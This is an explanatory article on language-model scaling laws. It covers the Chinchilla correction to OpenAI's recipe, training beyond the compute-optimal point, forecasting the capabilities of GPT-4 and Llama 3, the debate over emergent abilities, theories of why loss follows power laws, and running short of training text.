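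| Compute (FLOP) | Without a floor (OpenAI) | With a floor (DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.64 | 2.61 |
| 10^22 | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| 10^24 | 1.66 | 1.91 |
| 10^26 | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| 10^28 | 1.05 | 1.74 |

Although OpenAI and DeepMind used different text and tokenizers, their loss curves are within 2% of each other at 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP. At 10^28 FLOP, OpenAI's curve is 40% below DeepMind's. A planner considering an increase from 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP would expect loss to fall by 0.61 using OpenAI's curve, but by only 0.17 using DeepMind's.

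The exponents look even further apart than the curves. Pearce and Song compare OpenAI's exponent for compute, 0.057 before the batch-size correction, with 0.155 to 0.178 for DeepMind's formula. The larger exponents apply only to the part of the loss above the floor. Pearce and Song also simulated data from DeepMind's formula, again over OpenAI's range and without counting embeddings. When they fitted a law with no floor to that data, they got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069. Most of the apparent threefold difference came from the choice of equation and whether embeddings were counted.

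The curve without a floor drops below DeepMind's published floor of 1.69 at about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, close to where Kaplan and colleagues had expected their own laws to fail. Their warning was good, but the close match is partly luck, and the refit has since moved the floor to 1.82.

Estimates of the floor also depend heavily on which runs are fitted. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024), a fit to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter gave a floor of 0.17, and adding longer runs raised it to 1.45. The equation may also change. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of OpenAI's and DeepMind's. In one test far outside the fitted data, its prediction error was 1.6, compared with 9.8 for DeepMind's formula, but in another test the two were about equally accurate.

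### Smaller models and more text

With the correction, developers could use the same amount of training compute to get a better model that also took less compute to run. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, so Chinchilla needs a quarter as much compute per token as Gopher. It also needs less memory because it is smaller.

Compute-optimal training required much more text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated from training curves that a compute-optimal model of GPT-3's size would need 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times what OpenAI had used. A trillion-parameter model would need 21 trillion tokens and more than 200 times Gopher's compute. Developers who had been planning models of that size now had reason to wait and collect text. Even for Chinchilla, DeepMind had gone through its copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times.

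The faulty formula made the need for training data look even larger. It gave 94 trillion tokens for a trillion-parameter model, while DeepMind's other two methods gave 21 and 27 trillion. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling*, a web article on the replication, lists later work that relied on the published values, including a popular essay by nostalgebraist about running out of data and some of Epoch AI's own research on how much compute automating research would take.

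### Training past the compute-optimal point

A compute-optimal model is the cheapest way to reach a given loss only if nobody uses the model afterwards. Sardana and colleagues added the cost of use and looked for the model that reaches a given loss with the smallest total:

total compute = 6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

N appears in both parts, so heavy use favours a smaller model trained on more text to make up for its size. In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in use. The option that needs the least total compute is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28%. Processing the 10 trillion tokens would take 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP with the larger model and 2.7 × 10^23 with the smaller one. However, the developer has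 to guess the demand before training begins.

The calculation assumes that small models keep learning from very large amounts of text. To check this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters. Loss kept falling up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and up to 1,000 for some of the larger ones. It fell more slowly than predicted by a formula fitted at ordinary token-to-parameter ratios, so the formula probably overstates the savings at extreme ratios. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) fitted scaling laws for models trained past the compute-optimal point, so developers can still use small runs to plan such training.

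Meta had already acted on the same reasoning with its Llama models, whose parameters anyone can download. It used 2 trillion tokens for the Llama 2 family and 15 trillion for Llama 3. Ermut, in *LLM Scaling Laws*, gives the resulting ratios:

| Model | Year | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 2023 | 143 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 286 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 1,875 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 37 |

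In four years, the ratio of training tokens to parameters rose from under 2 in one prominent model to nearly 2,000 in another, although Meta kept its largest model much closer to 20. Training at ratios far above 20 is now routine enough that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a deliberate way to get a small model that is cheap to run.

The refitted formula gives a rough estimate of the trade-off. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would have a loss of 2.02, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. It would take about 20% more compute to train than Chinchilla but only a ninth as much to run. These figures apply to DeepMind's text and model design, and Meta had better versions of both by 2024.

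### What two years of the wrong recipe cost

OpenAI published its recipe in January 2020, and DeepMind published the correction in March 2022. Pearce and Song write that the error led developers to use "vast amounts of compute" inefficiently. The refitted formula implies that a compute-optimal model could have matched GPT-3's predicted loss with about 60% of the compute, Gopher's with about half, and Megatron-Turing NLG's with about a third. The last estimate is the least certain, because Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fits poorly at very low ratios of tokens to parameters. Still, waste clearly grew as developers followed the recipe to larger budgets.

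Even so, the larger models were better than the smaller ones before them. Adding parameters lowers the loss even when adding text would lower it more, and loss changes so little near the best split that a developer can miss it by a wide margin and still make progress. OpenAI's curve for loss against compute, which people used to justify using more compute, was also roughly right over the range OpenAI had tested, even though its advice on how to divide that compute between parameters and text was wrong. Porian and colleagues found that two of OpenAI's errors nearly cancelled in the curve, since poor settings made small models look worse than they were and the incomplete count made them appear to use less compute than they did.

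This limited the damage to investors, because chips bought to train a model like Gopher could train one like Chinchilla just as well. Other plans were harder to change. A developer that had gathered only as much text as the 2020 recipe required had 300 billion tokens when it needed 1.4 trillion, and one that had already trained an oversized model had to pay the extra running costs for as long as it kept the model in service.

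## Predicting GPT-4 and Llama 3 before training them

With the corrected recipe, developers knew roughly how to divide a budget between parameters and text. They also wanted to know, before paying to train a particular model, what it would be able to do. OpenAI published such forecasts for GPT-4 in 2023, and Meta did so for Llama 3 in 2024. The forecasts came close but covered only a few measures, and researchers still disagree about how many other abilities developers could predict this way.

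### GPT-4: loss and coding scores

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), much of the project went into finding training methods that behave predictably at every scale, because GPT-4's size made it too expensive to tune by trial and error.

To predict GPT-4's final loss, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained with the same method, each using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that the smallest used about one ten-billionth. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results from it, and the final loss was very close to the prediction.

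The test text was OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, and plotted compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

OpenAI also forecast scores on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. The team found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed an approximate power law in compute, C:

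−(average log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

The logarithm makes early progress visible. Pass rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 are far apart on a logarithmic scale, though both look close to zero on an ordinary chart. In an invented example with k = 0.15, a small model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, so the negative logarithm of its pass rate is 4.6. A thousand times more compute divides this by 2.8, giving 1.6, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 20%.

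For this forecast, OpenAI used models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

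The fit works only if every model in it solves every problem at least once in a large number of attempts. It can therefore predict how a weak ability will improve, but not when an ability the models lack will appear.

Some trends reversed. Among earlier models, larger ones were less accurate on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. GPT-4 did well on it, so extending the earlier trend would have given a prediction in the wrong direction. The report also has no advance forecast for the bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of test takers.

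### Llama 3: choosing a size and forecasting a score

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives more detail about planning. Meta had a compute budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its largest model, almost 50 times what it had used to train the largest Llama 2, and had to decide how big the model should be.

For Llama 3, Meta first trained test models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, at compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. It used DeepMind's method of fitting parabolas to find the best model size at each budget. The best number of training tokens grew as about the 0.53 power of compute. Extending this trend to the full budget, 3,800 times the compute of the largest test run, gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta then trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

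The parabolas became flatter around their lowest points as the budget grew, which made such a long extrapolation less risky. Meta expected a slightly wrong model size to hurt performance only a little. The recommended ratio was about 41 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's. Because the exponent was above 0.5, the best ratio rises slowly with compute, and in Meta's experiments it would have been in the twenties at 10^22 FLOP. By Meta's own law, the 405-billion-parameter model was close to compute-optimal.

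Meta used the best small models to forecast benchmark scores in two steps. It first measured their loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions and fitted a line relating this loss to training compute. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating the loss to accuracy. It included the Llama 2 models in this second fit because, presumably, the small models alone covered too little of the curve's upper part. The Llama 2 models had used more training compute than the small models, but they had a different tokenizer and mix of training text.

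Because the curve is S-shaped, the same fall in loss can change accuracy by very different amounts. While a model's accuracy is still near chance, its loss on the answers can fall a good deal with almost no change in accuracy. In the middle of the curve, a similar fall raises accuracy by many points.

Meta reported its forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. The forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute, by Meta's count, and slightly underestimated the finished model's score. This is impressive for one benchmark, but weak evidence about others. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the method as the traditional approach.

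Another of Meta's experiments shows that results from small models may not hold for large ones. When the team ended the training of an 8-billion-parameter model with practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, its scores on them rose by 24.0% and 6.4%. Doing the same with the 405-billion-parameter model made a negligible difference.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

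| Task | Compute with little or no success | Compute with clear success |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and similar sums (GPT-3) | below 2 × 10^22 FLOP | 2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| MMLU exam questions (several models) | 10^22 FLOP | 3–5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Word in Context (several models) | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected this was because it reads text in only one direction. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the one-directional design and about eight times GPT-3's compute, so abandoning that design because of GPT-3's results would have been premature.

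The thresholds are not fixed, however. Wei and colleagues noted that better training text could bring an ability out in a smaller model.

### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, and errors on different tokens are independent, the score is about p^L. Errors are not independent in practice, but the approximation matched the general pattern of the published results.

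In the following invented example, the answer has ten tokens, and the loss on each token halves from one model to the next.

| Loss per token | Chance of getting a token right | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 0.40 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 0.20 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero for the first two models and then climbs quickly. The first model would probably score zero on a 100-question test, since it produces about one perfect answer in 3,000 attempts.

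Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but generated many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the jumps others had reported on BIG-bench involved exact matching or multiple-choice scoring, both of which give full credit or none. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the jumps disappeared when they scored the probabilities the model gave each option.

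Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even while accuracy was flat, but this did not let them predict where accuracy would start to rise sharply. In practice, the jump is still real to someone who needs a correct sum, because an answer with four of its five digits right is no use to them. Smoother scoring may still help the developer anticipate it.

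Later experiments found some jumps that better scoring does not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of 12 benchmarks, scores rose smoothly as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematics word problems, models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The probability of the correct choice, a continuous measure, showed the same threshold on the two exam benchmarks. The Brier score, also continuous, began to improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this need not mean the models were getting better at the task.

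A developer who knows the threshold can use a scaling law to estimate the compute needed to reach it, but the threshold is hard to find beforehand. The 28 smaller models in the study, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, all stayed close to chance on those four benchmarks, so their scores did not show where improvement would start.

Chance may also contribute to sudden jumps in ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that learned addition from different random starting points. The models' scores on sums of lengths they hadn't trained on fell into clusters, even under a continuous measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It is still unclear which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change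 inside the model.

### From loss to benchmark scores

The abrupt cases might be rare exceptions, in which case a planner could mostly ignore them. To find out how well loss predicts ordinary benchmark scores, Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. They related the average error rate on a group of benchmarks to the loss L:

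average error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ are fitted numbers. When fitted to runs that took a twentieth of the compute, the formula predicted the 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error on 17 benchmarks to within 0.05% of its true value. For a smaller model trained on much more text, the prediction was off by 3.6%.

The 0.05% error makes the method look more accurate than it is. When the researchers removed the largest model from the fit, the error grew to 10.6%. Predictions for four individual benchmarks were off by 2% to 82%, depending on the benchmark and the training text. An average is easier to predict because errors in opposite directions cancel. The researchers had also chosen the 17 benchmarks from a set of 46 by keeping those on which a 154-million-parameter model already scored at least 10 points above chance, which excluded tasks that only larger models can do.

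Lourie and colleagues re-examined all 46 tests in 2025 and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, scores jumped, fluctuated, got worse with scale or had no clear trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a question-answering test, models trained on one web collection looked better than those trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

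The 39% figure is a good reason not to assume that any given benchmark will follow a neat curve. It is less useful as an estimate for the largest models, because no model in the data had more than 6.9 billion parameters and some benchmarks were probably too hard for all of them. The results also depended on the experimental setup. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had an irregular trend in Gadre's data and a clean one in another group's. Lourie and colleagues limited their conclusion to current practice and thought better techniques might solve the problem.

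Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) soon reported better results in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They carried out 130 runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. After correcting multiple-choice scores for guessing, they fitted the negative logarithm of accuracy directly to compute as a power law, much as OpenAI had done for HumanEval. They skipped the intermediate step of predicting loss because they thought that errors from the two steps compound. For models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, the predictions were off by two percentage points on average. The error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K.

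This is the best evidence that individual benchmarks can be predicted, but the extrapolation was shorter than Meta's, which covered a factor of 3,800. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted their curves only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, so their method, like OpenAI's, can't predict abilities that have yet to appear.

Studies from 2026 have helped to explain the conflicting results:

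- *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple formula fits every task, since some scores rise, some level off and some fall. Its solution is a neural network that learns from the past scores of publicly available models. Across 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.
- In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models with 14 million to 600 million parameters fell on a single curve for each benchmark, with scores improving steadily as loss fell. This held whether the developers repeated their training text or paraphrased it.
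- Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame poor tuning for much of the trouble with small models. They fitted laws for loss to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. With four combinations of training settings per model size, they could see no law at all, and only with 256 did they get an accurate one.

In the last study, Lourie and colleagues are noticeably more hopeful than the sceptical 2025 paper with the same lead author. Earlier work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same data with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even if their designs differ. Lourie and colleagues assume this in their experiments. They also warn that extending a loss curve far beyond small models still compounds small errors.

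### Do the laws cover what users care about?

In June 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI Scaling Myths". In its opening, reproduced in *Problems with so-called AI scaling laws* (2024), they called the apparent predictability of scaling "a misunderstanding of what research has shown". They argued that the laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word, which matters little to users, who care about what a model can do. Larger models had gained new abilities so far, but Narayanan and Kapoor saw no law that would make this continue.

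In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue that a large training run could disprove the claim that error falls as a power of compute, because its error could miss the predicted curve. But no result could disprove the claim that new abilities will emerge as error falls, because it doesn't specify which abilities or when, and a believer can always say that the next model will have whatever ability this one lacks.

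The best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is a separate regularity that connects loss to abilities. Models trained on the same text to the same loss get roughly equal scores, and OpenAI and Meta both predicted scores that users would recognise as useful. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that abilities would be predictable if researchers had measures that change smoothly, but thought these would be hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills. OpenAI already had such a measure for programming, the logarithm of the pass rate. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about tasks that combine skills still has some support, since Apple's largest error was on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps.

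The forecasts work for abilities that smaller models already show to some degree, so they do not support the broader claim that more scale will always bring new abilities. A developer that changes its training text may also need to refit the forecast. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that later training can change benchmark scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute, so the forecasts apply most directly to base models.

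## How the law depends on text, and what happens when text runs short

OpenAI and Meta could forecast their models because each had enough text of one kind for both the small runs and the large one. A developer that has to reuse text, or switch to another kind, can't rely on the same fit. How much this matters depends partly on why loss follows a power law. Researchers have proposed several explanations, most of which trace the exponent to the structure of the text.

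### Where the power law might come from

One of the earliest explanations treats a network as a way of approximating a smooth surface. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, assumed that the features useful for prediction vary along d independent directions. A model with N parameters can cut this space into about N small regions and fit a straight-line approximation in each. The side of a region then shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error of the approximation grows as the square of the side, and the loss as the square of the error, which gives:

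L ∝ N^(−4/d)

In d dimensions, halving the side of every region takes 2^d times as many parameters. When d is large, progress is therefore slow, but the power law holds over a very long range.

The formula worked well for small networks in which Sharma and Kaplan controlled d, and for image classifiers, but less well for language. OpenAI's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but measurements inside GPT-type models gave at least 90. This mismatch does not refute the theory, which allows loss to fall faster than the formula predicts when the data has a simple structure, but it does mean that the formula cannot be used to predict the exponent for text.

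In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assumed that prediction depends on many separate facts and skills, that a model either has each one or lacks it, and that models learn the most frequently used ones first. Suppose the kth most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to k^(−(a+1)). After a model has learned the first n skills, the missing ones add a loss proportional to n^(−a). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, N, and the loss falls as N^(−a). If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, n grows more slowly with the amount of text, D, and the loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)).

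To test the idea, they trained networks on 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each task suddenly, yet the average loss fell smoothly. The same process could explain why language models gain some abilities abruptly while their loss curves stay smooth. In language models, however, the loss on most tokens fell at several scales, so if the idea is right, most predictions must depend on many skills.

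The theory's relation between the two exponents does not fit language well either. With OpenAI's parameter exponent of 0.076, the theory gives a data exponent of 0.071, but OpenAI measured 0.095. With the parameter exponent from the refitted Chinchilla formula, it gives 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. The faulty fit that DeepMind originally published happens to agree better with the theory.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) instead examines a model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside it. A model a few thousand numbers wide has to represent more than 50,000 tokens as well as abstract concepts, so their representations overlap, which researchers call superposition. When many representations share m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them averages about 1/m, and overlaps cause errors. In a simplified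 model, loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, so the power law there comes from geometry and hardly depends on the text.

Liu and colleagues measured a width exponent of 0.91 across four families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. This is close to the predicted value of 1. Converting the Chinchilla exponent from parameters to width gives 0.88. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that these measurements concern the layer that produces a model's output and do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. A stronger test would change the amount of overlap and check whether the loss changed as predicted.

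If Liu and colleagues are right, this kind of scaling is nearing its limits because widening a model has become inefficient. They expect depth, the number of layers, to matter more above 70 billion parameters. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu attributes the benefit of depth mainly to layers averaging out one another's errors.

The most precise explanation so far is in Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They predicted the exponent for data from two measurements of the text, with nothing left to adjust:

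1. Tokens that are far apart in a text are less correlated than close ones. At a distance of n tokens, the correlation falls as n^(−β).
2. With P training tokens, random noise in the observed correlations is about 1/√P. A model can use only correlations that stand out from this noise, so the length of context it can use grows as P^(1/(2β)).
3. A longer context makes the next token easier to predict. The uncertainty above the floor falls as n^(−γ).
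4. Together, these make the reducible loss fall as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, so the predicted exponent was 0.185. Ten times as much text should lengthen the usable context 3.7 times and cut the reducible loss by 35%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The loss of models trained on each collection fell at about the predicted rate. But the usable context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and can process passages of more than 100,000. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds at that scale, and whether some undiscovered design could have a larger exponent.

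In all of these theories, randomness in the text produces a floor, but they also differ on what else could end the power law. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that further progress might at some point require finding new dimensions that only very large models can detect. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney et al., 2022) presents a statistical model in which performance levels off when the power law in the data ends. None of these theories gives a scale at which the power law would end for language.

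### Power laws from random walks

If patterns in the data cause the power law, it should disappear when the data lacks them. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) tested this with a random network of 8,192 points and about 50,000 links. They trained small two-layer transformers to predict the next point in random walks on the network, which moved at each step to a randomly chosen neighbour. Neither the network nor the walks contained power laws.

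The loss followed power laws anyway, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Power laws fit better than exponential curves, with a squared error about 7 times lower for model size and 24 times lower for data. A power law in data is not very surprising here, because estimating the probabilities by counting moves would also give an error that falls as 1/D. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) calls this variance-limited scaling, in contrast to resolution-limited scaling, where the exponent depends on the data. Still, the experiment shows that the loss can follow a power law even when the data contains none.

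Barkeshli and colleagues then made the sequences more like language in stages. They used text that preserved only how often each token follows another, then text generated by small transformers, and finally real web pages.

| Training sequences | Estimated floor | Exponent for size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | – | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text from token-pair frequencies | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
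| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

As the sequences became more complex, the exponent for model size fell by half, so loss fell more slowly as models grew. The exponent for data changed less. The size exponent also depends on the training method. With a more common way of setting starting values and learning rates, along with longer passages and larger batches, it was 0.35 for web text instead of 0.50. A better method may therefore be able to raise it.

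Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that ideal tuning at every size might remove the power law for model size, since small models often fail because they are hard to train, not because they are too small to represent the answer. They also warn that their exponents depended on which runs they included in the fit.

Scaling works only if several practical conditions hold. The training objective must keep rewarding better prediction without offering shortcuts. The text must contain learnable patterns at many levels of rarity, including those behind the skills users want. The network must be able to represent these patterns and pass a learning signal through all its layers, the optimiser must remain stable, and the hardware and software must work reliably across very many chips. A fault in any of these can flatten a loss curve, and some bugs do serious damage only at large scale. A developer whose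 large run misses its forecast should therefore check its code before concluding that the scaling law is wrong.

### How much text is left

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate includes only text good enough for training and allows for some reuse. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, since updated), the paper behind the estimate, projects that if trends continue, developers will be training on datasets as large as the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. Training on more text than is compute-optimal brings the date forward. According to Silicon Canals, using five times the compute-optimal amount would move it to 2027 in one of Epoch AI's scenarios.

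*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year while web text grows by 3%. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the compute calls for twice the text, so demand for text would double each year. On a rough calculation that starts from the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024, demand would pass 100 trillion in 2027, 300 trillion in 2028 and 1,000 trillion in 2030. A tenfold error in the estimated stock of text would change the date it runs out by only a little over three years.

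The growth of compute matters more. A compute-optimal run on 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and need 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, about 700 times the compute used to train Meta's largest Llama 3 model. If developers doubled their pretraining compute every year instead of quadrupling it, they would take twice as long to reach a run that large. If they trained on 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, they could use the whole stock with a fifth of that compute.

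Some kinds of text run short before text as a whole does. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) points out that raw text is abundant but developers now filter it heavily, and that collections of mathematics, code and less widely spoken languages are often far smaller than developers could use. These shortages are a more immediate problem than the one Ilya Sutskever's remark that there is only one internet might suggest.

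### Training on the same text again

The obvious response is to go through the text more than once. The Chinchilla formula assumes that every token is new, so Muennighoff and Rush (2025), in the journal version of a 2023 study with several co-authors, adapted it using 400 training runs. They replaced the number of training tokens with an effective number, D′:

D′ = U × [1 + r(1 − e^(−R/r))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and r controls how quickly repeated text loses its value. Lyu, in lecture slides on the study, gives the fitted r as about 15.39. The formula then gives the following values:

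| Passes through the text | Worth this many times the unique text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

Training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on new text. Going from 16 passes to 40 takes two and a half times as much compute but increases the effective amount of text by only 43%. A similar correction reduces the value of parameters when a model is too large for its data.

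The four-pass rule became a common reference point, but the number varies. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan (2026) combined a theory of a simpler learning problem with experiments on language models, and found that the number of passes that help nearly as much as new data depends on the dataset's size and distribution. Larger datasets can be repeated more times, which helps developers with trillions of tokens.

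A more serious fault is that loss in the 2023 formula never rises with more passes. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often begins to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. According to Kim and colleagues, the 2023 study left out most of the runs in which this happened. Lovelace and colleagues therefore returned to the Chinchilla formula, counted repeated tokens as if they were new, and added a penalty:

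P × R × N/U

P is a fitted number. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the unique text. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, and a version of the penalty with more fitted numbers matched the results almost perfectly. They then gave each formula the same budget of 2 × 10^19 FLOP and 500 million unique tokens, and trained the model it recommended:

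| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff's | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace's | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

The best choice was a larger model and fewer passes, the reverse of what the 2023 study had advised. This result applies to ordinary training settings. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero, which discourages memorising. Increasing it to ten times the usual strength reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

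Kim and colleagues had gone further by asking how low the loss could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They trained on only 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, loss eventually rose as they added parameters or passes over the text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they tuned weight decay, raising it to as much as 30 times the usual value, larger models did better again. They also tried ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged.

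| Method | Lowest loss | Text the ordinary method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings, tuned | 3.75 | 1 times as much |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.3 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.2 times |

The last two losses are extrapolations to infinitely large models, and the ensemble figure also assumes infinitely many models. The best result from models they trained came from an ensemble of five, with 1.4 billion parameters each, and was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. The advantage held for training sets of up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted laws predict that it would continue beyond that. This is encouraging, but Llama 3 was trained on about 10,000 times as many tokens.

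An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, since every model in it has to process each token. Kim and colleagues largely solved this by distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of existing ones. A single 300-million-parameter model kept 83% of the gain from an ensemble of eight. To reduce training compute, *q0* (2026) combines snapshots from a single long run instead of training each model separately.

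Two other recent papers show that how developers repeat text matters as much as the average number of passes. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, from Apple, finds that developers can reuse a small specialised collection 15 to 20 times if they mix it with plenty of general text, which limits overfitting. But *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* finds that accidental repetition inside a large collection can be surprisingly harmful. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, when a moderately sized part of the collection appeared many times. So removing duplicates is still worthwhile, even for developers who plan to repeat text deliberately.

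### Synthetic text and better text

Developers can also have models write new training text. Kim and colleagues tested a simple version of this. They trained a 300-million-parameter model, had it generate text without a prompt, and trained a new model of the same size on a mix of the real and generated text. The second model was clearly better than the first and matched the loss of 3.43 they had estimated for an infinitely large single model.

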